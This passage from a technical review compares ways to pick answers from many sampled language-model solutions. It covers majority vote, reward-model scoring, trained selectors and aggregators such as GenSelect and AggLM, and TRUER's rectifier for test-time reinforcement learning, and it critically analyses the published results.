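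It also beat the score-weighted vote in 27 of the 30, but in some of those the weighted vote had broken down. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, the weighted vote scored 36% to 55% with one of the reward models, while the plain vote scored 76% to 79%. Negative raw scores might explain both this and the AceMath results. The most common winner depends only on the order of the scores, so their sign doesn't affect it. With a newer reward model from the Skywork family, the weighted vote was ahead in 5 of 15 combinations.

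Rakhsha and colleagues also grouped questions by the generator's success rate and the reward model's accuracy on pairs. Choosing from m solutions instead of all 128 hurt performance most where the generator was weak and the reward model was accurate. On these questions, best-of-N is most likely to find an outvoted correct answer.

### Minimum support

In Di, Ji and colleagues' *Best-of-Majority*, the count acts as a filter. The rule keeps only the responses that occur often among the N samples, then takes the k with the highest rewards. The setting allows k submissions, of which only the best counts, and k = 1 gives the usual choice of a single answer. Di and colleagues prove that, given enough samples, the shortfall from the best possible response is at most of the order of

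ε_opt + √(ε_RM² · C* / k)

Here ε_RM is the reward model's estimation error, ε_opt is its error on the best response, and C* is a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the generator rarely produces that response. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to C*. If C* is one over the probability of the best response, lowering that probability from 25% to 1% multiplies the second term by five. Submitting four answers instead of one halves that term. Unlike the vote and best-of-N, the rule doesn't get worse as N grows, and it outperformed both on mathematics problems.

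The filter removes rare answers before the reward model can wrongly select them. In the pool of eight, requiring at least two solutions per answer would remove 9, which has only one. This would have prevented the earlier error, in which the mean rule returned 9 because its single solution scored 0.79. But if 9 had been correct, the filter would still have removed it, whatever its score. The filter also doesn't help select the correct answer, 18, because 12 survives too and has the top score. A cutoff of three solutions would leave only 12.

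A cutoff set as a number of solutions is easier to meet in a larger pool. An answer that the generator gives 5% of the time appears at least twice in 6% of pools of eight, but in 84% of pools of 64. If the cutoff is instead a share of the pool, such as 10%, sampling more solutions makes that answer more likely to be excluded.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, test a softer version, known as pessimistic verification, alongside the weighted vote. It returns the answer with the highest value of

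mean score − α · ln N / (n + 1)

where n is the number of solutions that give the answer. They set α to 0.5. In the pool of eight, the penalty is 0.17 for 12, 0.35 for 18 and 0.52 for 9. The wrong answer 12 wins with 0.53, against 0.39 for 18, although 18 has the higher mean. With α below about 0.095, 18 would win. The right value also depends on the range of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten would make the same penalty almost irrelevant.

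This penalty shrinks as more solutions are sampled. With 80 solutions in the same proportions and with the same mean scores, the answer 12 still wins by 0.66 to 0.63, but with 800, 18 wins by 0.72 to 0.70. In a weighted vote, 12 would keep its advantage from having more solutions however many were sampled. Pessimistic verification penalizes a low count only because a mean of few scores is less reliable. This helps outvoted answers only if the reward model gives them higher scores on average.

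### More samples or more checking

Montgomery and colleagues mainly study how to allocate a fixed amount of compute. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score solutions in a single pass, without generating text, and compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons at length. The solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. The table shows accuracy in percent using the small scorer and 32 solutions per question.

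| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Both combined rules beat the vote on all four sets, even though the scorer alone did worse than the vote on three of them. The gains are small. On AIME 2025, pessimistic verification added 2.5 points, which is less than one of the contest's 30 problems. The published 95% intervals, about half a point either way, are based on repeated draws from the same stored solutions, so they leave out the uncertainty from having so few problems.

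Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took about 2.0 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. Scoring them with the small model added 2%, while checking each once with Heimdall added over 150%. Heimdall worked best with two checks per solution, but the compute needed to generate and score 32 solutions is enough to generate and double-check only about eight. Montgomery and colleagues found that the small scorer with either combined rule beat Heimdall below about 2.2 × 10^16 operations. They combined Heimdall's verdicts with the count too. Above that compute level, the benefit of extra samples had started to level off and Heimdall did better.

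The advantage depended heavily on the budget. When the budget was measured as running time on one GPU instead, the small scorer led by 15.3 points (the headline figure) at 13.8 minutes per problem and by 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes.

Much of the reason for preferring more samples is that a judge can't select a correct answer that was never sampled. That reason doesn't apply when the correct answer is already in the pool but outvoted. More samples of the same kind then help the combined rules only by steadying the estimate of each answer's mean score. If the small scorer scores the popular answer higher, a careful check by a better judge may be the only thing that helps. The comparison reports average accuracy over all problems, so it can't show how the two approaches perform on problems where the correct answer is outvoted.

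### New attempts as evidence

ARBITER, by Cai and colleagues, looks for further evidence in new attempts by the same model. It starts with 24 ordinary solutions and compares only the two most frequent answers. The model then makes about 24 "framed" attempts, in which it first states which quantity the question asks for, what the entities and units are, and which operations connect them. In about four "guided" attempts, the model receives a one-sentence reading of the question, taken from the solutions that reached one of the two answers, and tests that reading by solving the problem again.

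With subscript 1 for the majority answer and 2 for the runner-up, the score is

Δ = log[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f · log[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g · log[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

where b, f and g count the ordinary, framed and guided attempts that reached each answer. The reliability weight r_f is the share of all framed attempts that ended in one of the two answers, and r_g is the same share for guided attempts. A source whose attempts scatter over other answers therefore counts for less. ARBITER switches to the runner-up if Δ is positive.

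Cai and colleagues work through a case in which the majority was wrong.

| Attempts | Majority answer | Runner-up | Log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 18 | 4 | −1.335 |
| Framed | 8 | 13 | +0.442 |
| Guided | 0 | 4 | +1.609 |

They set both weights to 1 for this illustration, which gives Δ = 0.716 and a rescue. With 24 framed attempts, their formula for the weights would give r_f = 21/24 = 0.875, and Δ would fall to 0.66.

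Adding up all the attempts would have kept the wrong answer, by 26 to 21. The log ratios instead treat each source as one opinion, because attempts by the same model can repeat the same mistake and a larger batch shouldn't win just because of its size. This gives the four guided attempts enough influence to outweigh the 18 to 4 vote, even without the framed ones. If one of the four had reached the majority answer, Δ would have been negative and the wrong answer would have stayed.

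The test covered three open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH and high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. Across the 6,267 cases from all nine combinations of model and dataset, ARBITER changed 168 answers. It corrected 78 wrong answers, replaced 35 correct answers with wrong ones, and replaced 55 wrong answers with other wrong ones. The net gain was 43 correct answers, or 0.7 percentage points. The majority was wrong and the runner-up correct in 273 cases, and ARBITER selected the correct answer in 29% of them. It overturned about 0.6% of the correct majorities.

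An excess of 78 over 35 is unlikely to be luck, but Llama-3.1-8B accounts for 30 of the 43 net rescues, and in seven of the nine combinations the net gain was four answers or fewer. In the paper's abstract, Llama rises from about 78% to about 82% on the MMLU questions, but the main rule reached 80.0%. The higher figure seems to come from a variant that adds a correction from the model's internal activations.

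Cai and colleagues also report the rules that failed. The table compares ways of using the new attempts on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with Qwen3-4B, where the vote was right 94.5% of the time.

| Rule | Changes | Rescues | Regressions | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARBITER | 16 | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Vote among framed attempts, one style of prompt | 34 | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| The same, several styles | 48 | 16 | 19 | −3 |
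| The same, several styles and temperatures | 61 | 19 | 30 | −11 |
| Attempts made after seeing two readings side by side | 172 | 16 | 131 | −115 |
| Guided attempts alone | 215 | 6 | 176 | −170 |

The guided attempts, which decided the published case, would have done very badly on their own. They are harmless in the combined rule mostly because few majorities are close enough for four attempts to overturn. On these questions, ARBITER did no better than a vote among the framed attempts in a single style, although that vote made twice as many regressions as ARBITER and lost its advantage when the prompts varied.

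Asking the model to judge pairs of summaries, one for each answer, led to 1 rescue and 6 regressions. Having it review its own solutions lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.1%. In another run, adding more samples to the vote on 593 uncertain questions led to 3 rescues and 10 regressions.

The size of the majority was a better guide than most of these methods. The median lead was a third of the votes where the vote was wrong and the runner-up right, compared with 92% where the vote was right but not unanimous. A rule that used only vote counts and changed the answer to about seven questions gained four, as many as ARBITER. Cai and colleagues describe it as the best of several such rules, though, so its gain may be partly luck.

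ARBITER needs about 28 extra solutions per question, plus the text that describes each reading, so it more than doubles the compute. On GSM8K, a plain vote among 56 solutions was no better than a vote among 24 for any of the three models. The extra solutions therefore have to differ from the first ones to help, though this comparison didn't match the compute exactly or include the other two sets.

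### A classifier for split votes

The evidence can also come from how a debate among models unfolds. In He, Qiao and colleagues' *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. They then read one another's answers and revised their own in two rounds. In 686 cases the final vote split two to one, and in 175 of those the outvoted model was right.

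He and colleagues trained a classifier made of decision trees to predict when the dissenter is right. Ten of its 22 inputs describe the debate, such as how often the models changed position and how much support each side's reasoning received. Four describe the pattern of votes. The other eight are GPT-4o's assessments of each side's reasoning, such as a quality rating from 1 to 5. The classifier overturned the majority only if its predicted probability exceeded a threshold.

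| Method | Dissenter right | Dissenter wrong | Share right | Reported net effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge of the whole debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 |

The classifier made only 48 changes, so a simple binomial interval for its 81.2% runs from about 68% to 90%. A larger worry is that He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark on the same predictions they used to measure the gain. Positive results on all six benchmarks are therefore unsurprising, because a high enough threshold can avoid almost any loss. With the best single threshold for all six, also chosen on those predictions, the gain fell from 1.71 to 1.08 points. He and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting, which is greatest for a benchmark such as ARC-Challenge,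 with only 33 split votes and five changes.

The paper counts the dissenter as wrong in 511 splits and treats the majority as right in all of them. This is doubtful because, combined with the vote's published accuracy, it would mean that the models were right in only about 61% of the GSM8K cases without a two-to-one split. Both answers were probably wrong in some splits. If this was true of at least 25 of the judge's 94 apparent errors, the judge's net effect would have been positive. He and colleagues did read the classifier's nine errors, and judged the majority clearly right in six and the question ambiguous in the other three.

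They attribute the judge's poor result to blind spots it shares with the debating models, and argue that a classifier which isn't a language model avoids them. The comparison can't establish this, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and acted only when confident, while the judge had to rule on every split. A judge that could abstain might have done better. This judge did have some skill, since the dissenter would have been right in only 25.5% of splits chosen at random. Its ratings also improved the classifier, whose gain fell from 1.71 to 1.43 points without GPT-4o's eight inputs.

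### Programs and stronger models

Ma and Zhang compared three sources of new evidence under the same rule. A model's 16 responses determine the vote, and another answer replaces the winning answer only if at least k of eight new attempts agree on it. The new attempts are further reasoning by the same model, programs that the model writes and a computer runs, or reasoning by a second model. They tested three open reasoning models (R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) on 150 questions from five recent mathematics contests. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 responses 43% of the time (95% interval, 32% to 56%).

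Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. It did so in 1% of cases with k = 5, in 0.1% with k = 6, and never under stricter rules. This is because the new attempts come from the same distribution as the old ones. If each attempt has a 25% chance of reaching the correct answer, five or more of eight new attempts will reach it less than 3% of the time. The next table shows the outcomes, in percent, when the vote was wrong and the rule required five of eight.

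| New attempts | Too few usable answers | No answer reached five | Wrong vote confirmed | Vote changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, reasoning | 4.8 | 59.9 | 30.8 | 4.5 |
| Same model, programs | 29.1 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 19.9 |
| More accurate model | 4.7 | 37.7 | 16.5 | 41.1 |

Programs failed to give a usable answer far more often than written reasoning did, but they confirmed the wrong answer about a third as often. Ma and Zhang prompted the model to compute the result by search, exact arithmetic or solving equations, and discarded programs that only printed a number. A program can still be based on a misreading of the question, but it avoids slips in long calculations and can check every case, whereas written reasoning might skip some.

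With k = 5, programs made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. With k = 6, they made 2.59 rescues and no regressions, a gain of 2.59 points (95% interval 1.04 to 4.37). When all eight had to agree, the gain fell to 1.70 points and came from changes on only eight different questions.

Observing no regressions on 150 questions is still compatible with a true rate of about 2 per 100, which would cancel most of the gain. The interval for regressions shrinks to zero because resampling the questions can't produce an event that never occurred among them. Ma and Zhang report all four thresholds and don't recommend one, so the result at six of eight still needs testing on new questions.

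A smaller experiment with gpt-oss-20b tested whether running the programs matters. It ran the programs and, separately, had the model predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.5, while the predictions never changed a vote. This is the most direct evidence that running the programs, and not just the different prompt, adds information, though the 15 changed votes came from only five questions.

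Judging the existing answers gave mixed results. When a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among R1-8B's five most frequent answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of contests but fell by 1.1 points on another. When R1-8B checked its own candidates under a strict rule, accuracy rose by 0.1 points on each set.

A second model's reasoning can outweigh a wrong vote more often, but if that model is stronger, one could use its answer instead. The table compares the combinations for k = 5, with votes among 16 responses from a single model. Intervals are in brackets.

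| Model that votes | Model that can overrule it | Change from the first model alone (points) | Change from the stronger model alone (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | +7.1 | −4.7 [−9.1, −0.4] |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | +14.0 | −0.7 [−4.0, +2.4] |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | +4.7 | +1.8 [−0.7, +4.4] |
| gpt-oss-20b | R1-8B | −2.0 | −2.0 [−5.3, +0.9] |
| Qwen3-30B | R1-8B | −1.6 | −1.6 [−4.7, +1.3] |
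| Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.0 [−2.4, +2.4] |

None of the six combinations clearly beat the stronger model alone. The largest apparent gain came from letting Qwen3-30B overrule gpt-oss-20b, but its interval includes zero, and the gain shrank to 0.4 points when the rule required six of eight.

Requiring more agreement doesn't solve this problem, because every case without enough agreement goes back to the weaker model's vote. With a more accurate second model, raising k from 5 to 8 cut the rescues from 9.04 to 0.52 per 100 cases. The share of changes that were rescues also fell, from 84% at k = 7 to 54% at k = 8, but the 54% figure is based on five questions.

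The comparison is even less favourable after accounting for compute. A vote among only the eight responses from gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B scored higher than combining them with R1-8B's 16 responses, at every threshold Ma and Zhang tried.

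## Training a model to choose among or combine solutions

A rule that overrules the vote uses a fixed formula to weigh each answer's vote count against other evidence. Researchers have also had language models read all the sampled solutions and weigh the evidence themselves, and have trained small models to do this. Some of these models choose one of the solutions, while others, called aggregators, write a new one.

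In the pool of eight, a selector can return only 12, 18 or 9. An aggregator could notice a mistake that all eight solutions share and answer 15. Its effect on accuracy is therefore

change in accuracy = (rescues + new correct answers − regressions) / number of questions

where a new correct answer is one that no candidate gave. An aggregator can beat the vote by a wide margin without recovering a single outvoted answer.

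### GenSelect

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reasoning model the problem and a numbered list of solutions, and has it return the number of the best one. The prompt instructs the model to group the solutions by final answer, explain the contradictions between answers, eliminate solutions with clear errors and compare the rest in detail. The model reasons at length before choosing and can count how many solutions support each answer, but the prompt doesn't specify how much weight to give that count. To save space, the list contains summaries of the solutions, which worked about as well as the complete reasoning.

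For some models, around 16 solutions fill the prompt even when summarized. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports unstable results above 32 solutions for this reason. Toshniwal and Sorokin's team therefore runs a knockout between groups. With 64 solutions, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then chooses among the four winners. This takes five comparisons in two rounds, compared with 63 in six rounds for a knockout between pairs. Accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

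A knockout can still eliminate a rare correct answer. If only one of 64 solutions is correct, it has to win its group and then the final, where the other three finalists may all give the same wrong answer.

The next table shows results on 256 problems from the AIME and HMMT contests, with 64 solutions to each from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. QwQ-32B was also the judge, except in the second row.

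| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Vote | 68.4 |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 66.8 |
| Judging each solution separately | 69.1 |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1 |
| GenSelect, vote among eight runs | 73.4 |
| Coverage | 85.2 |

The vote missed a correct answer that was among the samples on 16.8% of the problems. Eight runs of GenSelect scored 5.0 points higher than the vote, a gain of about 13 problems, so they recovered at least 30% of the missed answers.

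Selection also compared well with sampling more solutions. When Toshniwal and colleagues generated 16 solutions and ran 16 selections, QwQ-32B scored 71.9%, compared with 68.0% for a vote among 32 solutions. For the stronger DeepSeek-R1-0528, the figures were 87.1% and 84.4%. With four solutions and four selections, DeepSeek did slightly worse than a vote among eight. These comparisons match the number of generations but not the compute, because the model must also process the list of candidates for each selection.

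### Small selectors

Small models do poorly with the same kind of prompt. When Qwen3-1.7B chose among eight of its own solutions to AIME 2024 problems, it was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a random pick and 63.3% for the vote.

One remedy is to train a model to imitate correct selections. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* had QwQ-32B make a million selections from lists of 2 to 16 solution summaries, and kept as training examples the 565,000 in which it chose a correct solution. These examples include easy lists on which following the majority was enough to choose correctly.

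Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-1.7B to choose among solutions. They took 37,000 mathematics problems that the original Qwen3-1.7B solved in fewer than half of its attempts, and built lists of 2 to 16 of its solutions. At least one solution in every list was correct, and at most half were. The copy wrote a comparison of the solutions and chose one, and it received a reward if that solution was correct. They trained a second selector on programs in the same way, using unit tests to determine which programs were correct.

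The table gives the mathematics selector's accuracy in percent with eight solutions per problem.

| Solutions from | Contest | Vote | Untrained selector | Trained selector | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME24 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME25 | 52.6 | 38.3 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT25 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME24 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
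| Qwen3-8B | AIME25 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT25 | 50.0 | 46.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 |

Most of the improvement on AIME only brought the selector level with the vote, which it then beat by about two points, or roughly half a problem out of 30. It did much better on HMMT25, where it chose correctly on almost every problem for which Qwen3-8B had produced a correct solution. But even a perfect selector would have beaten the vote by only two problems there. The published spreads, mostly one to four points for the trained selector, come from eight runs of each selector, so they don't reflect the uncertainty from having so few problems.

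On programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, training the selector on code raised its accuracy from 34.7% to 36.8%. A single attempt scored 33.5%, and coverage was 45.6%. An untrained 8-billion-parameter selector reached 41.2%. The researchers suggest that unit tests gave a noisier reward, because a faulty program can pass a short list of tests, and that programs have more details to check. Training on mathematics did nearly as well, at 36.5%, so part of what the selector learned may be how to follow the instruction to compare solutions.

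Training a model to choose a solution also takes less computation than training it to write one, because the software can check every candidate once before training and then look up the reward for any choice. Each newly written solution has to be checked separately.

### AggLM

Zhao and colleagues accept that cost in training AggLM, the aggregator that they compared with the AceMath reward models. Their prompt warns that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and asks the model to fix mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. The training works as follows:

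1. Qwen3-1.7B writes 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and the software divides them into 16 sets of eight.
2. The software calls a set hard if its most frequent answer is wrong, and easy otherwise.
3. The training data include all the hard sets and half as many easy ones.
4. A second copy of Qwen3-1.7B reads a set and writes eight new solutions. Each earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
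5. An update makes solutions with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

The update compares the eight new solutions with one another, so a candidate set provides no training signal about correctness if those solutions are all correct or all wrong. A hard set doesn't always contain an outvoted correct answer, because all eight candidates may be wrong. In that case, the aggregator earns a reward only if it solves the problem itself.

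On AIME25, AggLM scored 50.00%, compared with 45.89% for the vote and 44.85% for the same model with the same prompt but no training. It beat the vote on all four contests, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the 4.1-point lead on AIME25 amounts to little more than one problem.

AggLM's gain doesn't seem to come from extra mathematics training. Training the solution writer on the same problems raised its accuracy on AIME25 only from 35.7% to 37.2%. Aggregation used about 3,200 tokens of output, compared with 10,600 for an ordinary solution. On three of the four contests, AggLM with eight solutions beat a vote among 16.

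AggLM gained most over the vote when the leading answer had few of the eight votes, and roughly matched it when the leading answer had many. It may therefore help when a correct answer is narrowly outvoted, but do little when a wrong answer has a large majority. All eight candidates are also most likely to be wrong when the votes are scattered, so part of the gain may come from AggLM producing correct answers that none of the candidates gave.

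The averages for AggLM don't separate the outvoted correct answers it recovered from the correct majorities it overturned. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports the two cases separately for a different method, in which a model audits a tree of several agents' reasoning. That method recovered 65.35% of outvoted correct answers on GSM8K and kept 97.28% of correct majorities. On AMC problems, the figures were 81.82% and 91.67%, which could be as few as 9 of 11 questions and 11 of 12.

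### Hard and easy sets

Zhao and colleagues kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones. The last column shows the average accuracy over the four contests.

| Easy sets per 100 hard ones | AIME25 (%) | Average of four contests (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 46.06 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 48.65 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 50.00 | 46.5 |
| 270 (all of them) | 46.70 | 43.0 |
| No training | 44.85 | 41.5 |
| Vote, for comparison | 45.89 | 42.4 |

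When all the easy sets are included, the most frequent answer is correct in 73% of the training sets. An aggregator can then get most of the available reward by copying that answer, so training gives it little incentive to check it. The aggregator's accuracy was close to the vote's on all four contests, which fits this explanation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result of training only on hard sets to sparse rewards, since the aggregator fails on most of these sets and receives little to learn from. Its accuracy is almost the same as without training, which supports their explanation. The aggregator could also learn to avoid popular answers without reading the arguments, because the most frequent answer in a hard set is always wrong. If it had learned this thoroughly, however, it would have answered most of the questions on which the vote is right incorrectly and scored far below 46%.

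Neither explanation accounts for the second row. Adding five easy sets to every hundred hard ones produced most of the improvement, although rewards would still be nearly as sparse and avoiding the most common answer would still nearly always be right. The results are similar for every mixture from 5 to 50 easy sets, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Results from the selectors trained in 2026 also suggest that a few sets in which the most common answer is correct may be enough. No list used to train them had more than half of its solutions correct, but the correct answer could still have the most votes when the wrong solutions gave different answers.

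### Correct answers that no candidate gave

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which all eight candidate solutions to a problem about the area of a plane region are wrong, with answers including 15, 28 and 508. AggLM recalculates the area, considers switching to 508 because a candidate gives that answer, and ends with the correct answer, 510. In a second example, one candidate is right and AggLM adopts its answer. Zhao and colleagues selected both examples as successes, and they don't report how often each kind occurs.

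The contest results suggest that when the candidates are weak, it isn't rare for AggLM to reach a correct answer that none of them contains. AggLM was also given solutions that Qwen3-1.7B had written without its long reasoning. On HMMT24, 16.1% of these pools contained a correct answer, so no selector could have been right more often than that, but AggLM was right 17.0% of the time.

Large gains in this setting are therefore poor evidence that a model rescues outvoted correct answers. On AIME24, AggLM raised accuracy from the vote's 18.1% to 30.0%. But Qwen3-1.7B solves 50.9% of these problems in a single attempt when it reasons at length, without seeing any candidates. AggLM also reasons before it answers, so it would probably have scored higher by ignoring the eight weak solutions and solving each problem from scratch, although that takes more tokens.

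Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, argue that aggregation can't produce a correct solution from wrong ones, and that coverage limits its accuracy. In their tests with two 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy stayed below the coverage of the first four solutions through repeated rounds of aggregation. This doesn't prove the claim, because an aggregator could produce some new correct answers and lose as many existing ones. Their later results count against it. When they retested AggLM's kind of training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the coverage of four solutions on HMMT was 9.0%, but accuracy was 12.1% after one round of aggregation and 17.0% after three. Unless each prompt contained more than four solutions, some of the correct answers must have been new.

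ParaGator trains one model both to write candidate solutions and to aggregate them, with a different reward for each task. When writing candidates, the model is rewarded if at least one of several attempts succeeds. This encourages it to try different approaches, which addresses the problem of rare correct answers during generation. When aggregating, it is rewarded only for a correct final answer. After three rounds, ParaGator averaged 34.0% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 31.5% for training like AggLM's. The comparison doesn't include a vote, so it doesn't measure how many outvoted correct answers the aggregation recovered.

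### Larger models and other subjects

Trained selectors and aggregators have mostly been small, but some work on the output of larger models. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained aggregators with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, using five candidates per question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. With solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest aggregator averaged 56.1% over five mathematics sets, compared with 49.7% for the vote and 59.7% for coverage. With solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 42.0%, compared with 39.5% for the vote and 43.4% for a Qwen process reward model.

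When AggLM read solutions from Qwen3-8B, it gained less on AIME, about one point on each contest, but 8.4 points on HMMT24 and 4.3 on HMMT25. The evidence for much larger models comes from prompting without special training. It includes the GenSelect results with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that the open model Kimi-K2-Thinking beat the vote on four sets of competition problems when it aggregated its own solutions. These results show that large models can do the task, but not how much training would improve them.

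Outside mathematics, Qi and colleagues saw only minor gains over the vote on ARC-C and MMLU-Pro, which contain general and academic questions, and very little on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Their aggregator had no training on these subjects. Aggarwal's team did train on science problems whose answers are formulas, matrices or other mathematical objects. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only to solve problems improved from 24.4% to 29.2% when it aggregated its own solutions, and ParaGator reached 33.8%. Aggregation lowered the accuracy of the base model, which had none of this training, from 10.8% to 10.5%.

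*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) extends aggregation to agents, which take many actions before they answer. In one of its examples, the aggregator identified a correct minority answer, and in another it built a correct answer from attempts that were all wrong. Like the AggLM examples, these are selected successes and don't show how often either happens.

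### When popular answers become the reward

Popular answers can also serve as training labels. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model samples many solutions to a question with no known answer, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and rewards the solutions that reached it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, give an example with 32 solutions, where 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. The 18 receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The usual update subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each popular wrong solution a weight of +0.88 and each correct one a weight of −1.13. The update therefore makes the model less likely to produce the correct answer, and the next vote is more likely to reward the same mistake.

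Repeatedly training a model on its own majority answers can make it stop producing correct answers that were previously outvoted, and no selector can recover an answer that is not among the samples. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B produced at least one correct answer in 32 samples for 36 of 40 AMC problems. Afterward, it did so for only 31, although its single-attempt accuracy rose from 46.1% to 56.1%.

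TRUER adds a separate model, called a rectifier, that checks the popular answer before it becomes a label. It learns from a different set of questions with known answers. It reads one solution at a time, without being told how many others agree, and gives it a score from 0 to 9. If p is the score divided by 9, and c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

R = 1 − 2(p − c)²

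less 0.1 if the written reason contradicts the score. A confident mistake earns −1, while a score near the middle earns about 0.5 either way. Malformed or truncated output earns −1.2, which is even worse than a confident mistake. In one setup, only 440 of 3,648 training solutions were wrong members of a majority and only 153 were correct members of a minority. Shen and colleagues gave each of these groups three times the total weight of correct majority solutions or wrong minority ones. The rectifier therefore sees both kinds of disagreement between popularity and correctness, as well as ordinary cases.

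During the main training, the rectifier scores one solution that gives the most frequent answer. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the rectifier checks the second most frequent answer in the same way. If that answer is also rejected, no solution receives a reward, and the question's only effect on the update is a general pull towards the original model.

Shen and colleagues compared the two labelling methods on the same 92,160 solutions to MATH problems. TRUER reduced the number of wrong solutions that earned a reward from 4,012 to 1,081, but raised the number of correct solutions that earned none from 1,088 to 2,284. It replaced a wrong label with a correct one 48 times, and withheld 357 wrong labels and 99 correct ones. It therefore corrected labels mostly by not rewarding a mistake, and much less often by rewarding the outvoted answer. Removing the check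 of the second answer lowered final accuracy by 0.4 points, which was within the margin of error.

The rescues can matter for individual questions. One problem asks for the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined, which is 1, but the model often answered 3. On three occasions TRUER rejected 3 and rewarded 1, and by the end of training 24 of 32 solutions were correct, whereas all 32 gave 3 when the model was trained with majority labels. On another problem, TRUER rejected the popular answer eight times but never found a replacement, and the model didn't learn to solve it.

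TRUER improved single-attempt accuracy in all nine combinations of model, rectifier and question set. It takes more compute, so in five cases Shen and colleagues ran the ordinary training longer, until both methods had used about the same number of GPU-hours, not counting the rectifier's training. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent.

| Model and questions | Majority labels | Majority labels, extended | TRUER |
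| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC23 | 56.09 | 59.14 | 59.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME24 | 20.21 | 23.75 | 24.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC23 | 79.69 | 78.52 | 82.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard MATH problems | 79.82 | 80.36 | 80.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC23 | 49.45 | 47.50 | 60.23 |

Longer training closed 93% of the gap in the first row, 77% in the second and 63% in the fourth. It made the model worse in the other two rows, as expected if wrong majorities were reinforcing themselves. All the tests use mathematics and models with at most 8 billion parameters. They measure accuracy on the same questions the model trained on, though it trained without the true answers.

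The rectifier can also select answers after training. Shen and colleagues added up the amounts by which an answer's scores exceeded 4 and divided the total by the square root of the number of scored solutions, a compromise between the sum and the mean. This rule beat the vote among TRUER's solutions in all six tests, though the researchers had chosen it by trying alternatives on the same questions. On the two largest sets, the rule worked better with solutions from the model trained with majority labels, scoring 88.1% on 370 MATH problems and 87.2% on 600 hard ones, compared with 86.8% and 86.2% with solutions from the model trained with TRUER.
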